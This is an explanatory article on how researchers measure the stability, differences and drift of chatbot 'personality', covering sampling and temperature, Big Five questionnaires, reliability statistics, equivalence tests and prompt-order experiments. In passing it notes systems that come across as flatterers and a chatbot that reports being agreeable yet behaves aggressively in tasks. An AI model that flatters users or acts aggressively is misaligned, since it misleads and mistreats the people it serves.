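# Measuring personality consistency and divergence across separately run AI systems

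## What is being compared, and what "personality" means here

People who use several chatbots often describe one as warm, another as blunt, and a third as cautious or flattering, and they call these differences in personality. Research on personality consistency and divergence tries to replace these impressions with measurements. Researchers repeatedly give the same questions or tasks to separately running AI systems, then measure how consistently each system behaves, how much the systems differ, and whether any of them changes over time. "Personality" here means a measurable pattern of behaviour, and the word implies nothing about whether a system has feelings or an inner life.

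Part of the interest comes from users. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, cite users who find that systems differ in initiative, caution, verbosity and willingness to push back, and who want to know which working style suits them. A developer's intentions are a poor guide to how a system will seem to users. Triantoro, in *AIs have ‘personalities’*, separates designed personality, which developers create through training and instructions, from the personality users perceive, and a system designed to be helpful may come across as a flatterer.

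Auditors and developers, by contrast, need to know whether a system has changed. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), users complained for weeks that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had quietly got worse. Some suspected that Anthropic had scaled it back to save computing power for other projects, but the company denied making any change for that reason. The complaint concerned skill more than personality, but either kind of dispute is hard to settle without measurements from before and after the supposed change.

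Other researchers use models as stand-ins for people. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) gives the example of a city office that tests the wording of a flood evacuation alert on simulated residents. If the simulated residents respond differently from real ones, the office may choose the wrong wording, and people who need to leave may stay.

### How a chat system produces a reply

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that training sets. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the next word in a huge body of text. The developer then fine-tunes the model on narrower material, and commonly on human ratings of sample answers, so that it responds as an assistant. Some of what users see as personality comes from fine-tuning. Raters reward warmth, directness or caution, and Triantoro points out that raters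 at different companies shape different characters.

A user's message changes the model's context but not its weights. The context is all the text that goes into the model: the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), the conversation so far and the new message. The model uses this text to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A token is a word or a piece of one, and averages about 3.5 English characters for Claude, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation for the next token. A two-hundred-word reply takes a few hundred draws, and an unusual draw near the start can change the rest of the reply.

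Temperature is the setting that controls how random each draw is. If token *i* has the score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, the probability of drawing it is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Dividing by a small *T* stretches the gaps between the scores, and dividing by a large one shrinks them. Neo4j's *GenAI and GraphRAG*, a course from a database company, works this through for three candidate words:

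| Temperature | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1.0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2.0 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Changing the temperature changes the words' probabilities but not their ranking. Suppose the three words are "agree", "neutral" and "disagree", and the context ends with a question from a personality test. At temperature 1, the same system gives "agree" in about two runs out of three and "disagree" in about one out of eleven. Someone who asks only once can't tell whether they got a common answer or a rare one.

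At temperature 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so in theory the answer repeats exactly. In practice it may not, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause to server load. Servers process users' requests in batches, whose size depends on how many people are using the service. Batch size affects the order in which numbers are added, and because computers round their sums, a different order can give a slightly different total. That can change which token scores highest when two are almost tied.

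Testers cannot always choose the temperature. Anthropic rejects any non-default value on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and Real Python describes the setting as deprecated on all Anthropic models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Testers of these models have to repeat the test and measure how much the results vary.

### Model, deployment, instance and agent

Suppose a company pays for access to one model and builds three products on it: a help desk that answers customers' complaints, a tutor for schoolchildren, and a personal assistant that keeps notes about its owner.

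The *model* is the trained set of weights, identified by its exact version, and all three products share it. A *deployment* is the model as served to users, with its system prompt, settings and serving software, so the help desk and the tutor are two deployments. An *instance* is one running conversation or process with its own context. If four thousand customers write to the help desk at the same moment, four thousand instances of one deployment are running. An *agent* is a system built on a model that keeps instructions or memory from one conversation to the next. Ana's personal assistant and Ben's start out identical, but after a month each has its own notes and they are two different agents. (Many papers use "agent" more loosely, for any model that works through a task with tools.)

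A formula in *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (2024) helps to keep these apart. It treats each reply as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the model's parameters, its instructions, the context and what the system has stored in memory:

$$\text{reply} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid \text{context}, \text{instructions}, \text{memory};\ \text{weights})$$

Two help-desk conversations have the same weights and instructions and differ only in context. The help desk and the tutor have the same weights but little else in common. Ana's and Ben's assistants differ in memory as well as in the current conversation. So if a tester finds the help desk more polite than the tutor, that is a difference between two deployments, and it may be due entirely to their system prompts. *A Case Study in Engineering a Conversational Programming Assistant's Persona* (2023) describes how minor changes to the opening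 text and examples in one assistant's prompt produced confident, insecure, kindly and arrogant versions of it.

This list omits hardware because a machine is a poor unit for comparing behaviour. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that a provider may route successive turns of a conversation to servers in different places, while a single processor may handle many conversations in parallel. They use "virtual instance" for the model as it runs on one conversation, regardless of the hardware, which is close to "instance" in the sense above. They also mention services that switch between a standard and a reasoning model partway through a conversation, so a careful test records which model produced each reply. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, asks which of these units a user is really talking to, but a tester can measure the behaviour of any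 of them without answering that question.

### Personality as a distribution of behaviour

For measurement purposes, a system's personality is the distribution of its behaviour over a stated set of situations. If the help desk's situations are refund requests, insults and questions it cannot answer, its personality is how often it apologises, gives way, pushes back or admits ignorance in each. A test that uses only polite refund requests measures only part of that personality.

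The idea comes from research on people. The psychologist William Fleeson described personality as a "density distribution" of momentary states: each person has a characteristic spread of behaviour, and circumstances largely decide which part of the spread appears. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) summarises his findings. Behaviour related to the standard personality traits often varied more within one person than between people, and lasting differences between people typically accounted for only 20 to 40 per cent of the variation. Harry and Feng write the same idea as an equation,

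$$Y = \tau + s(X) + \varepsilon$$

where *Y* is the behaviour, *τ* the person's stable level, *s(X)* the response to the situation *X*, and *ε* noise. A person who is formal with colleagues and jokes at dinner has a perfectly ordinary personality.

Likewise, if the tutor is reliably strict about exam answers and gentle with discouraged pupils, that variation is part of its pattern. The variation is noise if the tutor is strict in one run and gentle in the next with the same pupil and the same question. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to test different situations and repeat each one.

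Other definitions are in use. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 11 psychological questionnaires to 22 models and defined personality as the pattern of the responses. This is a special case of the broader definition in which the only situation is answering a questionnaire, and a model may behave differently in other situations. Gregory Serapio-García, who helped develop a personality test for 18 models, says in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) that a chatbot can report being very agreeable and then behave aggressively in real tasks. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) defines the "person" as an internal representation that researchers can alter to shift trait-related responses, and treats situation and behaviour as separate components. This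 definition includes a claim about what causes the behaviour, while the behavioural definition leaves causes open.

Writing style is the hardest thing to separate from personality. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) contains a prompt for guessing which model family wrote a reply, based on cues such as sentence length, hedging, politeness markers and typical openings. Two systems could differ on all of these and still grant the same requests and give the same advice. But the cues also include the language of empathy and rapport, which many tests would count as evidence of agreeableness, and Zhao and colleagues derive four of their six behavioural traits from word use. The border between style and personality therefore depends partly on the study, and a reported difference in personality between two systems may be a difference in vocabulary.

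Capability is what a system can do at its best. If the tutor makes mistakes in algebra, it probably lacks skill. But a lack of skill can be mistaken for a personality trait. For example, a weaker model that loses track of a long request can seem careless.

A persona, or assigned role, is a written profile that a model is told to act out. In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (2025), the system prompt gave each speaker a one-line persona, such as one with gentle and thoughtful language or one with bold and unapologetic language. The persona is part of the model's input, while personality describes its output. If a company tells its AI tutor to be patient and a test finds it patient, the result is valid for that deployment but doesn't show how patient the model is under a different prompt.

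### The Big Five and its questionnaires

Most tests borrow their traits from psychology. A trait is a tendency that shows in many situations and that researchers can place on a scale. The most common set is the Big Five, which *Beyond Static Personas* (2026), among many others, adopts as its framework:

- Openness: curiosity and interest in new ideas.
- Conscientiousness: order, diligence and reliability.
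- Extraversion: sociability and energy.
- Agreeableness: kindness, trust and cooperation.
- Neuroticism: proneness to worry and low mood.

A Big Five questionnaire consists of short statements, or items. The respondent rates each one, often from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 5 ("agree strongly"), and the tester averages the items that belong to a trait. Two items for agreeableness might read:

1. "I go out of my way to help other people."
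2. "I quickly lose patience with other people's mistakes."

The first item is forward-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates a high level of the trait. The second is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates a low level, so on a five-point scale the tester replaces the answer *x* with 6 − *x* before averaging. If the help desk answers 4 to the first item and 2 to the second, the second answer becomes 4 and the agreeableness score is 4. If the tutor answers 4 to both, its second answer becomes 2 and its score is 3, the middle of the scale. Questionnaires mix the two kinds of item so that a respondent that agrees with everything, a form of response bias, does not automatically score as highly agreeable.

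### Stability, difference and change

A tester can use a score to ask whether one system is stable, whether two systems differ, and whether a system has changed. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Suppose the help desk and the tutor each take the agreeableness test five times and score 4 every time. Both are stable, but the test shows no difference between them. A stable score alone doesn't show that a deployment has a distinct personality, because every deployment of the model might score 4.

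Now suppose the help desk scores 2, 5, 3, 5 and 5, and the tutor 1, 4, 1, 3 and 1. The averages are 4 and 2, a large difference, but both systems are erratic. A tester who ran each of them once could have got the help desk's 2 and the tutor's 4, and wrongly concluded that the tutor scores higher. Even with five runs each, the averages are rough.

Zhao and colleagues build this independence into their method. They computed 318 features of behaviour and wording from 27,803 records of models working on tasks, then tested separately whether each feature repeated within a task, held up across tasks and distinguished models from one another. A habit that nearly every model shares can easily pass the test for repetition but fail to distinguish models. Only 79 features passed all three tests.

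Change over time is separate from the difference between systems. If the company moves both products to a new version of the model and both scores fall from 4 to 3, each deployment has changed, but the difference between them has stayed at zero. Change over time is also separate from variation between runs. A system whose scores range from 1 to 5 in both January and June, with the same average, is erratic but has not drifted. If its average falls from 3.2 to 2.9 over those months, that counts as drift only if the drop is larger than ordinary variation between runs would produce.

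## How stability, difference and drift are measured

The usual measure of ordinary variation between runs is the standard deviation. If a system scores $x_1, \dots, x_r$ in $r$ runs, with average $\bar{x}$, then

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}{r-1}}$$

The help desk's five scores (2, 5, 3, 5 and 5) average 4 and have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Dividing the standard deviation by √5 gives the standard error, 0.63, which is roughly how far the average would move if the tester repeated all five runs.

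A small standard deviation shows only that a system repeats itself on these questions under this prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of variation in a score $A$ on question $x$, where $\epsilon$ stands for the randomness of one run:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[A]\big) + \mathrm{E}_x\big(\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big)$$

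The first term is variation between questions and the second is variation between runs. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Each model repeats its own answers on every run, so the standard deviation over runs is zero. But a new set of 100 questions would typically change either score by about five, so a lead of two does not show that the second model is better.

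Temperature 0 can also make a system look more stable than it is. A system that leans 51 to 49 towards "agree" over "neutral" will answer "agree" in every run. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the near-tie is still there, even though the output no longer shows it.

### Retest correlation and the ICC

A test-retest correlation compares two runs of the same test. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the answers to item $i$ in the first and second run,

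$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

A correlation of 1 means that the items kept their order and relative spacing, even if the answers changed. If every answer rises by one point between January and June, the correlation is still 1. Correlations across items also overstate the similarity of almost any two systems, because nearly all assistants agree that they like helping people and deny that they like hurting them. Subtracting each item's average first removes this shared pattern. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) does this for people who answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Of the variation that remained, 61.2 per cent was stable and 38.8 per cent was noise.

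Models usually look much steadier than people across repeated tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations between runs of at least 0.965 for all 25 models. But these figures are not comparable with those for people, who bring new moods and memories to a second test, as a model in a fresh context does not.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) takes a different approach and asks what share of the variation reflects lasting differences between the things measured:

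$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of repeated scores for the same thing, but studies differ in what they score. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly scores each task given to one agent, so a high ICC means that some tasks are consistently harder for that agent than others. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) repeatedly scores each agent set-up. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English, and calculated item-level ICCs for each model. A high ICC in that study is a sign of stability within one model and does not measure differences between models.

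The ICC also depends on which systems are in the sample. Ten nearly identical deployments will have an ICC near zero, however steady each one is, and adding one that behaves very differently will raise it. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* identifies two more problems. Because the calculation squares deviations, rare but severe failures can dominate the run-to-run variance. Pooling tasks with different average scores also inflates the ICC, because differences between tasks are then counted as differences between systems.

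### Measures of difference and change

The simplest measure of a difference is an effect size, which divides the gap between two averages by a typical standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

The help desk and the tutor average 4 and 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1.4, so *d*, the gap divided by the standard deviation, is also about 1.4. Psychologists would call that very large. But when a system barely varies between runs, even a trivial gap can produce an enormous *d*. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a *d* above 30 from three runs per condition and warns against treating it as an ordinary effect size, since the runs differed only because of server quirks. Testers should also report the gap in scale points.

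Comparing several traits at once requires a distance between profiles. For profiles $a$ and $b$ with $K$ traits, the common choices are

$$d_{\text{Euclid}} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k-b_k)^2} \qquad d_{\cos} = 1 - \frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert} \qquad d_{\text{corr}} = 1 - \rho(a,b)$$

Suppose the help desk's Big Five scores are 4, 4, 3, 5 and 2, and the tutor scores exactly one point lower on each. The Euclidean distance is 2.24, the cosine distance is 0.005 and the correlation distance is zero. The last two depend mostly on the shape of the profile. Euclidean distance also reflects the difference in level, but it grows with the number of traits, so a distance over sixteen traits is not comparable with one over five. It also gives more weight to traits with longer scales, which is why Shao and colleagues first rescaled their 20 dimensions to a common range.

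Averages can match when behaviour does not. If one system always answers 3, and another answers 1 half the time and 5 the other half, both average 3. Comparing whole distributions of answers exposes the difference. *AgentProv* (2026), a method for checking which model an agent service is running, uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. For a single question with a fixed list of options, the squared distance comes down to

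$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \sum_a \big(P(a)-Q(a)\big)^2$$

where $P(a)$ and $Q(a)$ are the probabilities that the two systems choose option $a$. For the example this gives 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, out of a maximum of 2. This version ignores the order of the options, so the step from 4 to 5 counts as much as the step from 1 to 5. For free text, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) counts how many tokens match position by position. One extra word near the start can then make two almost identical replies look unrelated.

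Identifiability is the accuracy with which a classifier picks the system that produced a set of answers:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct identifications}}{\text{all identifications}}, \qquad \text{chance} = \frac{1}{\text{number of systems}}$$

If every system contributes the same number of answer sets, chance accuracy is one divided by the number of systems, or 11 per cent for nine models. Shao and colleagues trained a classifier on questionnaire answers, and it identified models with 81 to 83 per cent accuracy on runs it had not been trained on. They also reached 67 to 78 per cent using only the pattern of questions that each model left unanswered. A classifier can therefore tell models apart even if they don't differ in the traits the questionnaire was meant to measure.

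A method can also beat chance by a wide margin and still be wrong most of the time. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) tested whether simulated users' answers could be matched to the right persona out of 75. About 231 of 1,500 attempts were correct, compared with 20 expected by chance. The researchers shuffled the labels 10,000 times to see what chance could produce, and 231 was far outside that range. Even so, about 85 per cent of the attempts were wrong.

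For drift, the basic measure is the change from a baseline, set against its standard error:

$$\Delta = \bar{x}_t - \bar{x}_0, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\Delta) = \sqrt{\frac{s_0^2}{r_0} + \frac{s_t^2}{r_t}}$$

Some studies divide the change in a score by a standard deviation to get an effect size. *PTCBENCH* (2026) does this for shifts in personality scores after life events described in the prompt. Drift is hard to detect in systems whose scores vary widely between runs. With a standard deviation of 1.4, a tester needs about 175 runs at each date for a fall from 3.2 to 2.9 to be twice its standard error. The baseline is also an estimate, so an unusually high first measurement will make the next one look like a decline.

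### Separating the deployment from the prompt

All of these measures can give a clear answer that holds for only one wording of the test. To find out how far a result depends on wording, testers need to give several versions of the test to every deployment and run each version more than once. ("Prompt" here means the wording of the test, not the deployment's system prompt.) The score of deployment $d$ under prompt $j$ in run $k$ is then

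$$Y_{djk} = \mu + D_d + P_j + (DP)_{dj} + \varepsilon_{djk}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $D_d$ is the deployment's lasting deviation from it, $P_j$ is the effect of a prompt on every deployment alike, $(DP)_{dj}$ is the extra effect of that prompt on that deployment, and $\varepsilon_{djk}$ is variation between runs. If a request for frank answers lowers everyone's agreeableness by 0.2 and the tutor's by a further 0.3, the 0.2 belongs to $P$ and the 0.3 to $DP$. The variances of these terms are the variance components.

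Now average each deployment's scores over $p$ prompts with $r$ runs each. If every deployment gets the same prompts, $P$ adds the same amount to every average and drops out of the comparison. Averaging $p$ independent effects divides their variance by $p$, and averaging all the runs divides theirs by $p \times r$. The averages therefore vary between deployments with variance $V_D + V_{DP}/p + V_R/(pr)$, where $V_R$ is the variance between runs. The share due to lasting differences is the reliability:

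$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V_D}{V_D + \dfrac{V_{DP}}{p} + \dfrac{V_R}{p\,r}}$$

Suppose the components are 0.04 for deployment, 0.06 for deployment-by-prompt and 0.09 for run, and the tester can afford 50 runs per deployment.

| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.84 |
| 25 | 2 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.93 |

With one prompt, the reliability cannot exceed 0.40 however many runs are made, because repeating a prompt does not average out its specific effect on each deployment. The tester cannot detect this problem because data from one prompt do not separate $V_D$ from $V_{DP}$. The tester would therefore attribute 0.10 to the deployments and calculate a reliability of 0.98.

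With one run per prompt, as in the last row of the table, run noise cannot be separated from the deployment-by-prompt effect. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran each altered prompt once in *Brittlebench*, so they treat their estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound. A sensible plan is to run a pilot with at least two runs per prompt, estimate the components, and then spend most of the budget on more prompts.

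When every combination has the same number of runs, the estimates come from the mean squares of an analysis of variance (for each source, the sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom):

$$V_R = MS_R, \qquad V_{DP} = \frac{MS_{DP}-MS_R}{r}, \qquad V_D = \frac{MS_D-MS_{DP}}{p\,r}$$

With three deployments, $V_D$ is estimated from only three averages, so it is very rough. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that models recommend, calculates intervals for its components by repeatedly resampling the data.

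This two-step procedure comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for human test scores. The first step estimates the variance components, and the second uses them to predict the reliability of untried designs. Testers can use the components, but not a single ICC, to decide whether to add runs or prompts.

The theory also separates relative from absolute comparisons. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models score 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls. For the trait "uncertainty", the reliability of the seven-model average was 0.90 for ranking the calls but only 0.65 for the level of the scores, because some models scored everything higher than others did. An absolute comparison of deployments adds $V_P/p$ to the denominator, since the prompts' shared effect no longer cancels. If $V_P$ is 0.05, the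 reliability of the ten-prompt design falls from 0.84 to 0.76. The lower figure applies when a tester compares scores with a fixed cut-off or with scores from a study that used other prompts. It also applies when each deployment gets different prompts, which is a good reason to give all deployments the same prompts.

### Measurement error and its assumptions

Messing extends the variance model to the whole testing process, including the choice of items and of LLM judges, which are language models that score the text of other models. At a fixed temperature, with $N$ items, $V$ prompt versions, $M$ judges and $R$ runs, the variance of the final average has the form

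$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item×prompt}}}{NV} + \dots + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NVMR}$$

Adding items shrinks only the terms divided by $N$. The usual confidence interval omits the prompt and judge terms, so with more data it narrows around the result for one particular prompt and judge. In Messing's simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' replies, intervals meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time did so only 78 per cent of the time with 2,000 comparisons. The one-prompt design above has the same fault. Its 50 runs give a standard error of 0.04, but the deployment's relative score is uncertain by about 0.25 when the prompt's specific effect is included.

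The framework depends on three assumptions. The first is that the prompt versions are interchangeable, meaning that they all measure the same thing in the same answer format. A rewording that changes the question does not test prompt sensitivity. In a test of multiple-choice questions, Messing excluded a prompt that did not ask for a letter, an omission that had caused the software to cut off many answers. Scoring those answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7 to 70 per cent.

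The second assumption is that effects are additive, with no interactions beyond two-way ones. The third is that the random effects are independent. Personality scores fit both assumptions poorly, because a deployment that averages 4.9 on a five-point scale has little room to vary, while one that averages 3 has plenty. Messing simulated four violations of the assumptions and found reassuringly small biases of at most 9 per cent, but none of the main demonstrations used personality questionnaires. The framework also cannot show whether the items cover the trait properly, so a precise score for agreeableness may still measure something else.

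### The distance that noise creates

Profile distances have a further problem: they are never negative, so noise cannot cancel out and always pushes them up. Take two identical systems, five independent traits, a run standard deviation of 0.3 and five runs per system. Each trait average has a variance of 0.09/5 = 0.018. The difference between the two systems' averages has twice that, 0.036, and adding up five traits gives 0.18. The typical distance (its root mean square) is therefore

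$$\sqrt{K \times \frac{2s^2}{r}} = \sqrt{5 \times \frac{2 \times 0.09}{5}} \approx 0.42$$

If the noise follows a bell curve, about one in twenty pairs of identical systems will appear more than 0.63 apart. Quadrupling the number of runs only halves that distance.

*SAC* (2025) compares models on sixteen traits and reports distances from 1.50, between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to 2.33, between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These distances correspond to typical gaps of about 0.38 and 0.58 per trait. Whether such gaps are large depends on how far apart repeated measurements of the same model would be.

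To measure how much groups of runs differ by chance, the tester runs the help desk ten times, splits the runs at random into two groups of five, and calculates the distance between the groups. Repeating this with fresh runs gives the null distribution, the range of distances to expect when there is no real difference. A distance between the help desk and the tutor, also from five runs each, counts as evidence of a real difference only if it exceeds nearly all of these. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) also builds its null distribution by drawing both samples from the same model.

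Shuffling labels does much the same thing with existing data. *PerfArena* (2026) compares the speed and efficiency of code written by 13 models, and its test shuffles the model labels on the solutions within each combination of conditions. Personality tests should likewise shuffle labels only within each prompt. Otherwise, differences between prompts enter the null distribution and can hide a real difference between systems.

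The self-comparison must also match the real comparison in everything except the system. If the help desk and the tutor run on different servers or in different weeks, a null distribution measured on one server in one afternoon will be too narrow. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* notes that the distance between two instances of the same model can be quite large, even at a reputable provider.

### Timing, repeats and multiple tests

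A model's scores can vary over time even when nobody has changed the model. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, put the same physics question to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for almost three months. They found no overall trend, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in the averages and moved the score by up to 14 per cent of the scale. They suspect that server load causes these rhythms but did not test this. The study covers one question and one model, and it measures accuracy, so similar rhythms in personality scores are only a possibility.

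A tester who runs the help desk on Monday morning and the tutor on Saturday night cannot tell whether a difference comes from the deployment or the time. Interleaving the runs in random order solves this and takes little effort. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading measurements evenly over one or more full weeks. Versions of a prompt should be interleaved too. Shao and colleagues collected answers to one version of their instructions in April 2026 and to the other in June, and they acknowledge that changes in the deployments may account for part of the difference. For drift over a long series, Tschisgale and Wulff used standard errors that allow for similarity between neighbouring measurements. Ordinary standard errors can be too small, which can make a slow fluctuation look like a trend.

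Another common error is to count repeated runs as independent subjects. Nine models tested five times each yield 45 profiles but not 45 independent subjects, because the five profiles of one model are nearly copies. The right sample size depends on the claim. It is the number of runs if the claim is about two deployments under one exact prompt, the number of prompts if the claim is that the two differ whatever the wording, and the number of systems if the claim is about a whole class of systems. Shao and colleagues compared three models from Chinese providers with six from elsewhere, and they call that comparison exploratory regardless of how many times each model took the test.

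Testers who make many comparisons will also find some differences by chance. Thirteen systems form 78 pairs, so at the usual 5 per cent threshold about four pairs would look different even if all thirteen systems were identical. With five traits per pair, there would be about twenty false alarms. *PerfArena* first tests whether the models differ at all and then applies Holm's correction to the pairs. With 78 pairs, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/78, the next below 0.05/77, and so on until one fails. Shao and colleagues used a less strict method, which controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the differences reported.

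### Showing that two systems are alike

A test that finds no significant difference does not show that two systems are the same. The help desk and the tutor differ by 2 points, with a standard error of 0.89 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.06 to 4.06. The difference is not significant because the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes 4 points, the full width of the scale, so five runs were too few to distinguish no difference from the largest possible one.

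To show sameness, the tester has to say in advance how small a difference must be to count as negligible. This is the margin, $m$. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests, which must reject both of these hypotheses about the true difference $\delta$:

$$H_{01}: \delta \le -m \qquad\qquad H_{02}: \delta \ge +m$$

An equivalence test at the 5 per cent level checks whether the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-m$ and $+m$, where $m$ is the equivalence margin. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) used a margin of 0.25 on a five-point rating scale. The difference between the two systems was 0.115, with a standard error of 0.069, so the interval ran from 0.002 to 0.229. The systems passed as equivalent, although the interval narrowly excluded zero.

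A difference can be real but negligible. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on puzzles in English and Korean, detected a gap between the languages for four models, but every gap was under 5 points, within the 10-point margin for a negligible difference. Very large samples make such results almost certain.

The result then depends heavily on the margin, and a wide one makes almost anything equivalent. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 percentage points for 28 pairs of models and repeats the test at 3 and 7. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the smallest margin that the data would support. For the help desk and the tutor, that would be about 3.7 points, which shows how little five runs can establish.

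Published claims of equivalence rarely meet this standard. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh also gives a formula for the sample size, but when the true difference is zero it yields about a 60 per cent chance of passing, not the intended 80, because both one-sided tests have to succeed. A version that allows for this is

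$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 1.282)\; s_{\text{diff}}}{m}\right)^2$$

If two systems each have a run standard deviation of 0.3, $s_{\text{diff}}$ is 0.42, and a margin of 0.25 points requires about 25 runs of each system per prompt.

Two systems with equal average scores may still have given different answers. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of them the two models had the same overall score, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. Two deployments can also both score 4 for agreeableness, one because it offers help readily and the other because it never loses patience. Before calling them interchangeable, a tester should also compare their answers item by item.

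## Experiments on prompt wording, question order and sampling

Controlled experiments keep the model fixed, change one feature of the test and record how far the answers move. Early personality tests of language models rarely did this, because each research group typically used only one prompt, which it had written itself. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, gave ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, using prompts from three such groups. One prompt had lettered options, one had numbered options, and one asked for a number from 1 to 5. The same model got very different trait scores from the three prompts, and reversing the options or the direction of the scale also changed the scores. Other early checks had mixed results. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) mentions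 one from 2023 in which an anxiety questionnaire was acceptably reliable for six of 12 models. All these models are long out of date, but later experiments use the same approach on a larger scale.

### Question order and paraphrase

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) describes PERSIST, an experiment with more than two million answers. The researchers used the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the 27-item Short Dark Triad, which covers manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. Each model saw one statement at a time and had to reply with a single digit from 1 to 5. Earlier questions and answers normally stayed in the context. Each model took the questionnaires 250 times, with the questions in a new random order each time, and the researchers calculated the standard deviation of its answers to each question.

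Most runs used temperature 0, so their results vary because of changes to the prompt rather than random sampling, apart from small effects of the serving software. Question order matters because it determines which questions and answers come before a given item. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) reports an extreme case for one pair of yes-or-no questions. In one order, 39 per cent of responses were yes to both questions and the rest were no to both, while in the other order every response was no to both. Responses to other pairs in the study hardly changed with order.

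In PERSIST, reordering the questions produced standard deviations above 0.3 points for single questions, even in models with more than 400 billion parameters. Larger models were generally more consistent, but they also gave more extreme answers. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that scores near the end of the scale have less room to vary, so part of their consistency may be a ceiling effect.

The abstract mentions 25 open-source models, while the methods section lists 29 models, including two closed ones from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Only 23 of the 29 were used outside the experiment on reasoning. The other six are from the DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Claude families. Of the 23, only four have 50 billion parameters or more, and only one, Llama 3.1 405B, has more than 400 billion. The finding about the very largest models at temperature 0 therefore comes from that one model.

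In the paraphrase experiment, a Qwen3 model wrote 100 rewordings of each question, and two of the researchers checked and improved them. In the four large models, rewording increased the spread beyond what reordering had produced, but it made no significant difference in the 19 smaller ones. Tosato and colleagues also replaced human experiences in the questions with things a chatbot might do, so that "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects". The spread stayed about the same. The instability is therefore probably not mainly due to the oddness of asking a chatbot about moods and sex lives, although nobody has validated the replacement questions as measures of the same traits.

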